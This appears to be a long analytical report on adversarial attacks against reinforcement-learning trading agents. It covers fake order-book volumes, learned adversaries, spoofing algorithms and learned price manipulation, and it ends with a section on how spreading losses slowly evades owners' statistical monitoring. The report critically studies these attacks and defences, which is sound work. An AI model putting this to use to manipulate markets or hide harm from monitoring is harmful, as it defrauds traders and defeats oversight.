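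### The victim

The attack targeted an extension of EIIE, a design in which one small network scores each asset separately. In the original tests by Jiang and colleagues, the three EIIE variants beat every rival strategy on final wealth and Sharpe ratio, though not on maximum drawdown. The extension, which Chen and colleagues call enhanced EIIE, also takes as input the volumes waiting at the five best bids and the five best asks. It traded 11 Taiwanese assets on minute-by-minute data from 2016. The tests covered eight rolling periods: the researchers trained the agent on one stretch of data, tested it on the next, and then moved both stretches forward.

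Enhanced EIIE also takes in the volumes of five bids and five asks for each asset, which adds 110 numbers every minute. These volumes help predict price moves, because a stock with many waiting buyers and few sellers is more likely to rise in the next few moments, and enhanced EIIE outperformed the original. But it is also easier to attack, because anyone with a trading account can change these inputs by placing orders.

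*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework For Financial Portfolio Management* notes that EIIE takes its previous weights as input to account for transaction costs. This should discourage needless trading, but the attack succeeded mainly by causing it.

### How the adversary spends its budget

Chen and colleagues built the adversary from the same enhanced EIIE design but trained it to lower the victim's result. At each step, the attack runs as follows:

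1. The adversary observes the market data.
2. It chooses a fake order volume.
3. The program clips that volume to what the attack budget still allows.
4. The program subtracts the volume from the remaining budget.
5. The victim chooses its portfolio weights from the altered data, and the adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward.

In simplified notation, with a requested volume $\tilde{v}_t$, a remaining budget $b_t$ and a victim's reward $r_t$,

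$$v_t = \min(\tilde{v}_t,\, b_t), \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - v_t, \qquad r^{\text{adv}}_t = -r_t.$$

A requested volume of zero means no attack, so a single output decides both when to attack and how strongly.

The study compares two learned adversaries, one greedy and one budget-aware. Only the budget-aware adversary observes how much of its budget remains. Suppose the budget is 1,000 units and the greedy adversary requests 400 whenever the market data show a certain pattern. It gets 400, then 400, then the last 200, and has nothing left for later opportunities, however good they are. The budget-aware adversary can learn to request 400 when plenty remains and to hold back when the budget is running low. The greedy adversary can't learn this because the same market data give it the same input, regardless of the remaining budget.

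### The results

The following table compares the learned attacks with FGSM and its iterated version. To make the reductions easier to compare, the last two columns show how many complete switches of the portfolio from one asset to another would cost the same fraction of what the victim would have had without an attack. Each switch costs 0.5%, from a commission of 0.25% on the sale and 0.25% on the purchase.

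| Attack | Average reduction in portfolio value | Fraction left | Equivalent number of complete switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.3842 | 0.62 | 97 |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.4023 | 0.60 | 103 |
| Greedy adversary | about 0.99 | 0.01 | about 919 |
| Budget-aware adversary | about 0.99 | 0.01 | about 919 |

The learned attacks were about nine times as costly as the conventional ones when measured in switches. The raw reductions understate this gap because they are fractions and can't exceed one.

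In their abstract, Chen and colleagues claim that their attacks were more than 30% more effective than FGSM and iterated FGSM, but the gap between the published averages is much larger, since 0.99 is about two and a half times 0.4023 and 59 percentage points above it. The abstract's figure may be a minimum meant to cover every test.

It is also unclear whether the loss of 0.99 is a proportion or a difference between two portfolio values. In a comparison of trading costs, the victim under attack finished with about 0.036 of its starting wealth when the commission was 0.25%. If the attack removed 99% of what the victim would otherwise have had, the victim would have multiplied its wealth by 3.6 without an attack, which is a lot for a stock portfolio over part of a year. If 0.99 is a difference, the victim would have finished at about 1.03, which is much more believable. The second reading seems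 more likely, although an average over several periods need not match one comparison exactly. That reading would put the damage at about 96% rather than 99%, or roughly 670 complete switches instead of 919. The losses from the two FGSM attacks would hardly change.

### Where the money went

The attack appears to have worked mainly by making the victim trade and pay commission. Under attack, the victim finished with about 0.92 of its starting wealth when trading was free, but 0.036 with the 0.25% commission. If it traded the same way in both cases, commission alone took about 96% of its money (0.036/0.92 ≈ 0.039), as much as 650 complete switches would cost. The victim may have traded less in the free case, however, because an adversary trained without commission is not rewarded for causing trades for their own sake.

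The figure of 0.92 compares the victim's wealth with its starting wealth, so it doesn't exactly measure the damage from bad asset choices. If the victim would have gained 5% on true data, for example, those choices cost it about 12%, which is still small compared with the loss from commission.

Splitting the adversary's reward into two parts helps to explain the imbalance. If the victim's reward is the logarithmic one used by Jiang and colleagues, then

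$$-r_t = -\ln(\mathbf{y}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_{t-1}) \;-\; \ln \mu_t, \qquad -\ln \mu_t \approx c\,\tau_t,$$

where $\tau_t$ is the turnover and the other symbols are as before. The first part depends on how the market moves. For a stock with an annual volatility of 20%, a typical movement in one minute is about 0.08%, and its direction is very hard to predict. The second part can reach 0.5% a minute, is never negative, and depends only on what the victim does. An adversary that learns from this reward soon gets a clear signal that turnover pays, and only a faint one about which asset will fall.

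*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) found a similar result for a different kind of trading agent, built on language models. It concludes that an attacker who feeds these agents false stories controls their decisions, but the market determines whether those decisions make or lose money. A single story forced roughly $16,000 of trades per agent, but raised profit by only about $30 if the story was bullish and $125 if it was bearish. A 0.25% commission on $16,000 of trades would cost the agent $40 every time.

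Repetition turns such small charges into ruin. A victim that switches its whole portfolio every minute keeps 99.5% of its wealth each time, and

$$0.995^{919} \approx 0.01.$$

Losing 99% would therefore take 919 minutes. According to the Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE), trading hours have run from 9:00 to 13:30 since 2001. That is 270 minutes a day, so the loss would take 3.4 trading days. The victim doesn't have to move everything at once, as the next table shows.

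| Share of wealth moved from one asset to another each minute | Turnover | Commission per minute | Trading days to lose 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 0.5% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.25% | 6.8 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.1% | 17 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.025% | 68 |

How quickly the agent loses money depends on how often it trades. An agent that makes one decision a day would need 919 trading days, more than three and a half years, to lose 99% through complete switches. The result therefore applies most clearly to agents that trade every minute and pay a substantial commission.

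The victim's heavy trading is still odd, because a complete switch costs about six times the typical one-minute movement of a stock. An agent that had learned about costs should rarely make one unless it will keep the new asset for some time. The fake volumes may have made the network predict unusually large gains, or exposed it to conditions its training had not covered. Alternatively, the agent may already have traded heavily on true data, leaving the adversary less to do. Comparing the victim's turnover with and without the attack would distinguish these explanations.

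### How much did planning contribute?

The learned attacks differ from FGSM in their goal as well as their horizon, so the gap between 0.4 and 0.99 is weaker evidence for planning over many steps than it looks. If FGSM pushes each decision as far as possible from the one the victim would have made on true data, as is common, it may cause little turnover, for example when the victim starts in asset A and would stay there on true data.

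| Attack | Holdings after steps 1 to 6 | Inputs altered | Total commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, A, A, A, A, A | 0 | 0% |
| Push the victim away from A at every step | B, B, B, B, B, B | 6 | 0.5% |
| Push the victim away from A at every other step | B, A, B, A, B, A | 3 | 3.0% |

Attacking at every step keeps the victim in the wrong asset, but the victim pays commission on only one switch. Attacking half as often makes the victim pay six times as much commission, because it returns to A each time it sees the true data. If the FGSM attacks behaved like the second row, that would explain why they did so much less damage. It would also explain why iterated FGSM was barely better than the plain version, since a stronger push into B causes no further trades.

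The example also weakens the case for planning, because an adversary could produce the same alternation by planning only one step ahead and moving the victim's weights as far as possible from its current holdings at each step. FGSM could also be used for this goal. Comparing such an attack with the learned adversaries would show what planning adds when both target turnover.

The greedy and budget-aware adversaries did almost the same damage, and the damage barely changed when Chen and colleagues cut the budget sharply. These findings are consistent, because information about the remaining budget helps only an adversary that is in danger of running out.

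The measure of damage may also be too insensitive to show a difference. For example, in a test of 20 trading days, or 5,400 minutes, an adversary with the budget to cause a complete switch every minute would leave the victim with practically nothing, a reduction of 1.00. With a quarter of that budget, it could cause 1,350 switches and the reduction would still be 0.999. With a sixth of the budget, an 83% cut, it could cause 900 switches and the reduction would be 0.989, about one percentage point lower than with the full budget.

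Another explanation is that very small fake volumes were enough to change the victim's decisions. That would be more worrying, because small fake orders are cheaper and less conspicuous than large ones. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to keep lowering the budget until the damage fell substantially, and record how many steps the adversary altered and by how much. The budget-aware adversary could show an advantage only at budgets low enough to limit the damage.

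### Would random errors have done the same?

Chen and colleagues do not report a control that replaces the chosen changes with random ones of the same size. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, had already compared adversarial examples with random noise on agents that learn from image pixels. They also used the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, to reduce how often an attacker has to intervene.

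A noise control matters more for a portfolio agent than for one playing a video game. Random errors in a game partly cancel out, but a portfolio agent pays commission on trades in either direction. If noise made the agent move 5% of its wealth between assets each minute, commission would consume 74% of its money in 20 trading days, more than either FGSM attack achieved on average. Without a noise control, it is hard to tell how much of the reported damage required an intelligent adversary and how much came from the agent trading too readily when its inputs are wrong.

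Chen and colleagues also did not test the attack against any detector, although they aimed to make the perturbations imperceptible and to alter fewer steps. A limit on fake volume is only a proxy for what a monitoring program would detect. An order that is small compared with the day's trading can still look strange if the stock rarely has orders that far from the best price.

A loss this fast would be hard to miss in the victim's account, whatever the inputs look like. Complete switches every minute cost 26% of the portfolio in the first hour and 74% in the first trading day. In the simulation, the victim keeps trading until almost nothing remains, but a real owner or a simple limit on turnover would probably stop it much earlier. To stay unnoticed, an adversary would have to cause less trading and accept a slower loss, so the reduction of 0.99 is best read as the damage possible when nobody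 intervenes.

### Other markets

Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on S&P 500 stocks and on currencies, which helps to show whether a learned adversary depends on peculiarities of Taiwanese stocks. These tests are weaker evidence about fake orders, because they use daily data, which contain no order book. An adversary can damage an agent that reads only daily data by changing the recorded prices or traded volumes, but that requires access to the data feed or a real effect on the market.

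Commission also accumulates more slowly on daily data. An agent that switched its whole portfolio on each of 250 trading days would keep about 29% of its wealth after a year, ignoring price movements. The agent's owner would have months to notice the loss.

### Fake orders that never fill

The simulation assumes that nobody trades against the adversary's fake orders. Chen and colleagues say this assumption suits the call auction that Taiwan used in 2016 but not continuous trading. In a call auction, the exchange collects orders for a short time, then executes all matching orders together at a single price. Bids below that price and asks above it remain in the book. Taipei Times (2020) reported that Taiwan had run such an auction every five seconds since 2014 and was the only major market to do so throughout regular trading.

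The auction limited the risk that an adversary's fake orders would be filled, because orders could execute only when the exchange matched them. A fake bid well below the likely price would usually go unfilled. But the adversary couldn't avoid the risk entirely. Since 2002, TWSE had published the best standing prices and volumes after each match, so a fake order had to go unfilled through at least one match before the victim could see it.

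Even a small chance of execution adds up over a long attack. If each fake order had a 0.1% chance of filling and the adversary placed 919 of them, the probability of at least one fill would be about 60%. With a 1% chance, the adversary should expect about nine fills. A fill wouldn't necessarily ruin the attack, but the adversary would have to buy shares it did not want or deliver shares it had offered to sell. The simulation leaves out these costs, so it can't show whether the attack would be worth the expense.

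The exchange replaced the intraday auction with continuous trading on 23 March 2020, a year before the attack study appeared, but kept call auctions at the open and close (The Taiwan Monthly, *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market*, 2024). Under continuous trading, a fake order can execute at any moment while it stands in the book. Shkilko studied the change and found that continuous trading came with a sizeable reduction in displayed liquidity (the volume visible in the book) and higher trading costs. Both effects might help an adversary, since a fake order of a given size would make up more of the visible volume and each needless trade would cost the victim more. It isn't clear whether they would outweigh the greater risk that the fake order executes.

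An adversary would also have difficulty getting access to the victim. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) argues that attacks based on the victim's gradients are obsolete for testing trading agents, because secure exchange interfaces protect the models. This objection applies directly to the FGSM attacks. The learned adversaries don't need these gradients, but an outsider would still have to train them on an imitation of the victim, because the real agent's rewards are normally private.

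## Can an attacker mislead a trading agent only by placing orders in the market?

In simulation, an attacker can mislead trading agents just by placing orders. An adversary that only traded in the same market as its victims took away most of their profits, but it also lost between 14% and 43% of its own capital. Nobody appears to have shown an attacker profiting by misleading a particular deep reinforcement learning trader with orders alone.

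### What an order costs

An adversary who alters a data feed can write any plausible number into it, and only the victim sees the result. Orders, however, must stand in the public book, where they tie up capital and may fill. A bid, for example, fills when others are selling, often just before the price falls, leaving the attacker with shares that lose value. Selling those shares costs fees and pushes the price down further. Other traders also see the orders, and their responses may strengthen or cancel the effect on the victim.

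An attacker also risks a fine, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal in the United States. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who places fake bids to sell shares at a higher price, and who weighs the extra revenue against the expected fine. The investor spoofs less as the fine rises.

How much these costs matter depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who only wants to harm a particular agent, such as a competitor, may accept a loss. Someone who wants to profit from the agent has to earn more from its mistakes than the orders cost. A trader who wants to move the market price doesn't care who responds and may harm a trading agent without knowing it exists.

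### Small orders against price predictors

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, measured how large an order has to be to mislead a neural network. Their networks were price forecasters, like those that Nehemya and colleagues attacked, and not reinforcement learning agents. Each network used one minute of Nasdaq order-book data for Ford, General Electric or Nvidia to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The data came from September and October 2019.

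The "price" here was an average of the ten best bids and ten best asks, weighted by the number of shares $s_i$ waiting at each price $p_i$:

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

This size-weighted average of bid and offer prices moves when somebody adds an order, even if nobody trades. With 300 shares bid at 99.9 and 200 offered at 100.1, the average is 99.98. A new bid for 1,000 shares at 99.8 lowers it to 99.86 because it adds weight to a low price, even though demand has grown.

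The attacker could add whole shares at any of these twenty prices. Each order stayed in the book until the historical record showed a trade at that price, and the program then counted it as filled. This rule is stricter than Chen and colleagues' assumption that fake orders never fill. The table shows the results for the multi-layer perceptron, one of the three types of network.

| Stock | Accuracy on the true book | Accuracy with random orders | Accuracy with chosen orders | Capital needed for the chosen orders | Their share of the book |
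|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| General Electric | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 | 2.4% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time, so the networks were barely better than chance even before the attack. Random orders did little damage even with a budget of more than $2 million, so the choice of orders mattered far more than their size. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them traded. This meant the attacker could shift the average only in coarse steps.

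Across all three stocks and all three network types, the attacks needed about $5,000 to $54,000 of capital and added at most 2.5% to the volume in the order book. The $5,000 figure is misleading because it covers only the attacks that worked, and the accuracy of the network it comes from fell by less than two percentage points.

The average attack cost less than one dollar before fees. Goldblum and colleagues explain that trades are rare on this timescale and that prices rise about as often as they fall, so gains and losses on filled orders nearly cancel. This average is a poor guide to the risk of any single attack. The figure also depends on the assumption that the rest of the market would have behaved as it did in 2019, whatever orders the attacker placed.

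Another reason these attacks were impossible in practice is that the attacker knew which way the price would move and saw the whole minute before choosing the first order. Goldblum and colleagues therefore computed a fixed sequence of orders on past data and replayed it on new data, without using future information. For Ford stock, sequences that made up about 1% of the order book fooled the networks on 10% to 40% of the inputs that they would otherwise have classified correctly and that were not already in the attacker's chosen class. The highest rate came from a network that the attacker had not used to compute the sequence. The networks were right only about 36% of the time, so even that rate corresponds to roughly a tenth of all inputs. Goldblum and colleagues did not calculate the trading losses that these errors would cause.

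### Markets in which other traders react

Replaying historical data cannot show how other traders would respond to the attacker. The usual alternative is an agent-based simulation, in which programmed traders send orders to a simulated exchange and their trades determine prices. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulates the entire market for this reason, whereas some earlier spoofing research inserted fake sequences into historical data.

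*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) models a market with two kinds of trader. Zero-intelligence traders ignore the order book and rely on their own noisy estimates of the asset's value. Heuristic belief learning traders use the book to predict which prices others will accept, so fake orders can directly mislead only them. Enhanced EIIE, the agent attacked in Chen and colleagues' experiment, was exposed in the same way.

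In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Foozhan Ataiefard and Hadi Hemmati put deep reinforcement learning traders into a market simulated with ABIDES, an open-source simulator. They used three market settings supplied by the simulator's developers. Each had its own mix of background traders, such as noise traders and momentum traders (who follow recent price trends), plus one market maker, which continually offers both to buy and to sell.

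The attacks targeted three trading agents. The baseline agent was an actor-critic model, in which one output of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. The ensemble agent contained three actor-critic algorithms and followed whichever had performed best. The industrial agent, from a company that worked with the researchers, resembled the ensemble but had further improvements that remain confidential. Each agent's inputs were the ten best bids and asks with their volumes, the agent's own cash and shares, and three technical indicators. A simulated day ran from 9:30 to 16:00 with a new snapshot of the order book every 20 milliseconds, or 1.17 million snapshots in total.

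The adversary saw the same market data as the victim and started with the same amount of money. It learned by advantage actor-critic, a method that averages the updates from several copies of a policy to reduce the effect of noise. It trained on only four days of data. The researchers ran each combination of victim and market setting for 50 days, with and without the attack.

### What the adversary learned to maximise

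The adversary's reward at each step was

$$R = (\text{Balance} + P - \hat{P})\,\alpha + \big|\pi(a \mid S) - \pi(\hat{a} \mid \hat{S})\big|.$$

Balance is the adversary's cash, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. In the last term, $\pi$ is the victim's policy. $S$ is the market without the adversary's order, where the victim takes action $a$, and $\hat{S}$ is the market with the order, where the victim takes action $\hat{a}$. This term rewards the adversary for changing how strongly the victim favours its chosen action.

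In the formula, Ataiefard and Hemmati define $P$ as the value of "the agent's" portfolio and $\hat{P}$ as its value after the adversary acts, but they don't make clear whose portfolio this is. The term makes sense as a reward for harm if the portfolio is the victim's, but if it is the adversary's, the minus sign rewards the adversary for losing money.

The last term can also miss a complete reversal. If the victim would have bought with probability 0.6 but, after the adversary's order, sells with probability 0.6, the term is zero. If the victim's probability of buying falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and it still buys, the term is 0.4, although its action is the same. The researchers use a similar difference to report how far the attack shifted the victims' decisions. This may explain why, in one setting, the industrial agent's probabilities shifted by only 16.2% on average, the smallest change in the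 study, while its average reward had the largest fall, from 0.919 to −1.094.

### What each side lost

Across all nine combinations, the victims' average reward fell from 0.623 to −0.711. The table averages each victim's results over the three market settings. The last column shows how much the victim would have had to earn in a day without an attack for the attack to cost the victim and the adversary the same amount of money.

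| Victim | Average reward without attack | Average reward under attack | Share of the victim's returns lost | Share of the adversary's capital lost | Daily return at which both lose the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | −0.91 | 88% | 17% | 19% |
| Ensemble | 0.68 | −0.62 | 74% | 26% | 35% |
| Industrial | 0.79 | −0.61 | 67% | 40% | 60% |

The more sophisticated victims lost less and cost more to attack. Each victim's rewards had a different distribution under attack than without it, and in a statistical test the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was less than one in a million.

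But the rewards are hard to reconcile with the returns. For the baseline and ensemble agents, the reward is the change in portfolio value, so a negative average means they lost money, but a victim that loses only 88% or 74% of its returns still makes a profit. The two measures may come from different kinds of run. For the rewards, the researchers compared the victim's decisions before and after each of the adversary's orders, while for the returns they ran two complete simulations in parallel.

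The paper's summary claims that the adversary consumed 427.77% less budget than the baseline victim, which is impossible because spending can't be more than 100% lower. The figure comes from dividing 87.94% by 16.66% and subtracting one, so the actual ratio is about 5.3 to 1. For the ensemble and industrial agents, the ratios are 2.9 and 1.7 to 1.

Even the corrected ratios are misleading because they divide a share of profits by a share of capital. Suppose the victim and the adversary each start with $100,000, and the victim would have earned 1% in a day without the attack. The victim loses 88% of that profit, or about $880. The adversary loses 17% of its capital, or about $16,700, which is 19 times as much. The adversary would lose less than the victim only if the victim would otherwise have earned more than 19% that day. By this measure, the experiment shows that an adversary can harm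 a victim at a high cost to itself, but gives no evidence that such an attack could pay for itself.

### How did the victims lose money?

Ataiefard and Hemmati recorded the counterparty to each of the victims' trades. Only 10% to 18% of the victims' losses came from trades with the adversary. They conclude that the adversary caused losses mainly by creating order books unlike those the victims had seen in training.

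That explanation is plausible, but the adversary's trades also moved prices. A victim that already holds shares loses money when the price falls, even if its decisions don't change. The researchers could have separated the two effects by replaying the victim's original orders in the market under attack. Any loss in that run would come from price changes alone, and the additional loss in the real run would come from misled decisions. Like Chen and colleagues, they report no control with random changes of the same size.

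The low share of direct trades also matters to an attacker who wants a profit. Most of the money the victim lost went to others, such as the market maker and the background traders, so the attacker would need some other way to collect it.

### Is the attack really gray-box?

The attack requires less access to the victim than FGSM does. Ataiefard and Hemmati call it gray-box because the adversary knows nothing about the victim's code, network design, parameters or training method. They say it uses only the market's state and the victim's chosen action, which many trading platforms make public.

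Calculating the reward requires more than placing orders. The formula includes the probabilities that the victim assigns to its actions, and exchanges publish orders but not these probabilities. It also compares the victim's responses to the market with and without the adversary's order, but an outsider can observe only the response that actually happens. In the experiment, the adversary also received the victim's inputs, including the victim's own cash and holdings, and the profit from each of its actions.

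Each adversary in the experiment trained against the victim it later attacked, not against an imitation. The results therefore describe an adversary who can query the victim freely, as the victim's owner could when testing it before use. An outsider would probably do less damage, but nobody has measured the difference.

### Algorithms that learn to spoof

Some trading algorithms may mislead others without anyone designing an attack. In *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), a reinforcement learning agent could spoof the market by placing a large fake sell order, cancelling it, and then buying at a better price. This action was built in, so the agent only had to learn when it was profitable.

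Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, removed the ready-made action. Their algorithm is a market maker that can place small or large limit orders, trade immediately at the market price, or do nothing. It wants to earn money without holding much inventory. Its state consists of its inventory and the imbalance between the volumes at the best bid, $V^b$, and the best ask, $V^a$:

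$$\omega = \frac{V^b - V^a}{V^b + V^a}.$$

A value of $\omega$ above 1/3 counts as buy-heavy, and one below −1/3 counts as sell-heavy. With 300 units at the best bid and 200 at the best ask, $\omega$ is 0.2, which is neutral. Adding 150 units at the best bid raises it to 0.38, which is buy-heavy.

Other traders respond to this imbalance. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, orders for the immediate purchase of Apple shares arrived about nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy. The orders placed when it was buy-heavy were smaller on average, so the volume bought was about four times as high. A market maker with shares to sell can exploit this response through two ordinary actions that together amount to spoofing. It places a large bid, which makes the book buy-heavy, and then replaces the bid with a sell order, which is now more likely to fill.

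Cartea and colleagues proved that this sequence is optimal for some levels of inventory tolerance if sell orders are more likely to fill than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and the reverse is true in a sell-heavy book. Both conditions held for all six Nasdaq stocks they tested, at decision intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds. In simulations based on Amazon shares, with a decision every five seconds, algorithms that started with no inventory spoofed between 21 and 25 times in 50 steps.

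They also found that the market maker was sometimes better off when its large fake bid filled, because it could resell the shares quickly while the book was still buy-heavy. This result depends on the generous assumption that a fill adds only one unit to the inventory, however large the order. If the whole order filled, the attacker would have much more to resell.

The model also assumes that other traders react to a fake imbalance as they normally would to a real one. If they learned to distrust large orders that soon disappear, spoofing would work less well. Cartea and colleagues partly address this by allowing for the chance that a large order fails to create an imbalance in the order book. For most of the stocks, their conditions still held when the order failed between a fifth and half of the time. For Cisco and Intel, the conditions held only when it failed at most 4% to 20% of the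 time, depending on how often the algorithm made decisions.

Such an algorithm would mislead trading agents that read order volumes, along with other traders. It is designed to profit from its own sales, so it works without knowledge of how an agent is built, a copy of the agent or access to its decisions. This makes the threat easier to imagine in practice than an attack on one chosen victim.

### Trading to move the price

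An attacker can also move the price with real trades. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a trader who starts and ends with no shares, so that any expected profit comes from the effect of its own trades on the price. In their model, a trade of size $v$ moves the price permanently by

$$f(v) = \theta\,\operatorname{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta}, \qquad 0 < \delta < 1,$$

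and the trader also pays a temporary cost of $\kappa v^2$. Because $\delta$ is below one, a trade four times as large has less than four times the effect, which means that many small trades move the price further than a few large ones.

In the extreme case, every trade moves the price by one cent, whatever its size. A trader buys one share eight times, starting at 100.00, and pays 800.28 in total while the price rises to 100.08. It then sells four shares at 100.08 and four at 100.07, for 800.60. If $\kappa$ is half a cent, the temporary costs are 20 cents, and the trader makes 12 cents. If each trade instead moved the price by one cent per share, the larger sales would push it down faster, and the profit would be zero.

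Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on simulated trades without giving it this model. At intermediate volatility, the agent found profitable ways to manipulate the market and outperformed a method that knew the form of the model but had to estimate its parameters. At low volatility, the model-based method did better because its estimates were accurate. At high volatility, both failed because random price movements hid the effect of the trader's own orders. An attacker who has to learn from a real market would face the same problem.

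Several algorithms may also move the price together. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a talk at the European Central Bank's forum, Goldstein (2026) described simulations from a working paper with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. According to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the simulated market contains a few informed speculators, arbitrageurs with limited means, and positive-feedback investors, who buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. When the asset's true value rises, the speculators buy heavily and push the price above that value. The positive-feedback investors follow, and the speculators sell as the price returns to the true value. The learning algorithms arrived at this pattern without communicating.

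The manipulation appeared when the algorithms could plan ahead, anticipating how their current trades would affect later opportunities. A simpler form of Q-learning, which only reacts to past outcomes, behaved differently. A portfolio agent that had learned to follow price trends could act like the positive-feedback investors and lose money to speculators who didn't know it existed.

Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over well to real markets because algorithms, unlike human subjects, cannot react to being in a laboratory. This argument applies only to the speculators. The other investors in the simulation follow rules that the researchers chose, and real trend-followers might stop after losing money a few times.

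*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, October 2026) trained three types of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies: a cautious arbitrageur, a herd-follower with a bonus for following momentum, and an agent labelled a "manipulator" with a bonus for turnover. The "manipulators" had the fewest episodes of stress, but theirs lasted longest. These results may not show what manipulators do to a market.

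"Stress" here means hours in which the agent's own strategy lost more than 2%. The agents traded separately and could not affect prices, so the "manipulators" could not manipulate the market. The researchers also ran only one training run per configuration and judged the results by eye, and the long episodes were most visible around a single crash. A bonus for turnover may simply have kept these agents trading while prices fell.

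*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), a theoretical reply, shows how far an agent's own losses can differ from its effect on others. In its set-up, a herd-follower changes its exposure in steps of one half, and its own stress episodes last at most two periods. When trades move prices, the same herd-followers make stress last longer for everyone. Aldridge and colleagues say the natural next step is a simulator in which all three types of agent trade in a shared order book.

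## Why is a slow attack harder to notice than a sudden one?

Chance moves a portfolio much further over a hundred days than over one, so a loss that would look alarming in a single day can pass for bad luck when it builds up gradually. How long a slow attack stays hidden depends on what the agent's owner compares. An attack that would take ten years to find in the agent's returns might take a month to find in a comparison that removes most of the effect of luck.

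### How much evidence a loss leaves

Suppose an agent's daily returns follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and an attack lowers one day's return by $L$. The owner sees the return $x$, measured from its usual average, and has to judge whether it came from the ordinary distribution $Q$ or from the shifted distribution $P$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much such data help. It is the average logarithm of how much more likely the data are under $P$ than under $Q$, when $P$ is true:

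$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{x^2-(x+L)^2}{2s^2}\right] = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{L}{s}\right)^2.$$

The last step uses the fact that $x$ averages $-L$ during the attack. If the adversary spreads the same loss over $n$ days, each day shifts by only $L/n$. Evidence from independent days adds up, so the total is

$$n \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{L/n}{s}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{L}{s}\right)^2,$$

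or one $n$th of what the sudden loss leaves. The table shows a 5% loss when $s$ is 1%.

| | All in one day | Spread over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the total return over the period | 1% | 10% |
| Size of the loss in standard deviations | 5 | 0.5 |
| KL divergence | 12.5 | 0.125 |
| Typical ratio of the two likelihoods | 268,000 to 1 | 1.13 to 1 |
| Chance of detection by a test with a 5% false-alarm rate | 99.96% | 13% |

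The 13% chance of detection is only slightly higher than the test's 5% false alarm rate. The figures for the sudden loss overstate the certainty of detection, because real markets produce extreme days more often than a normal distribution does. An owner would still investigate a 5% loss in one day, whatever its cause.

An adversary who keeps the loss within half a standard deviation of the normal random variation in returns can take 0.5% in a day, 5% in 100 days or 7.9% in a year of 250 trading days. The total grows with the square root of the time available, so each extra day adds less than the one before.

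An attack planned over a long horizon can still be sudden. Chen and colleagues rewarded their adversary for the victim's losses, but not for spreading those losses over time.

### Evidence builds up if the attack continues

The calculation above fixes the total loss. If the adversary instead keeps taking the same amount $d$ every day, the evidence grows with each day. A one-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real attack 80% of the time needs

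$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\,s}{d}\right)^2 \approx 6.18\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

days. A drag of 0.05% a day against daily noise of 1% therefore takes about 2,470 trading days to detect, or almost ten years. If a comparison removes nine tenths of the noise, it takes about 25 days. The next table also shows how much of its wealth the victim would have lost by then, relative to what it would have had without the attack.

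| Daily drag | Days to detect, noise of 1% | Wealth lost by then | Days to detect, noise of 0.1% | Wealth lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 | 12% | 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 620 | 46% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.05% | 2,470 | 71% | 25 | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 61,800 | 99.8% | 620 | 6% |

Halving the drag quadruples the time to detection, so a slower attack takes more money in total before the test detects it. The drag in the last row of the table would take 247 years to detect, which is longer than anyone will run the same agent, so the total loss by then doesn't matter in practice.

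Professional investors have the same problem when they judge fund managers. At a drag of 0.025% a day, the formula gives about 40 years, which is also how long people often say it takes to tell whether an active portfolio beats its benchmark. An abstract on IBM Research's *Emmanuel Yashchin* page cites that claim, then reports that a method that reassesses performance after every new return can recognise in 40 months that a portfolio is doing no better than its benchmark.

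Such methods also deal with a weakness of the figures above, which assume that the owner knows when the attack began and tests once. An owner who repeated a 5% test every day would soon get a false alarm by luck. For continuous monitoring, Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, use a standard result on detecting a change at an unknown time. If the owner accepts one false alarm every $\bar{T}$ days on average and each day under attack adds evidence of $I$, measured as KL divergence, the best possible delay is about

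$$\frac{\ln \bar{T}}{I}$$

when false alarms are rare. With a drag of 0.05% and noise of 0.1%, $I$ is 0.125, and making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 18 days to the delay.

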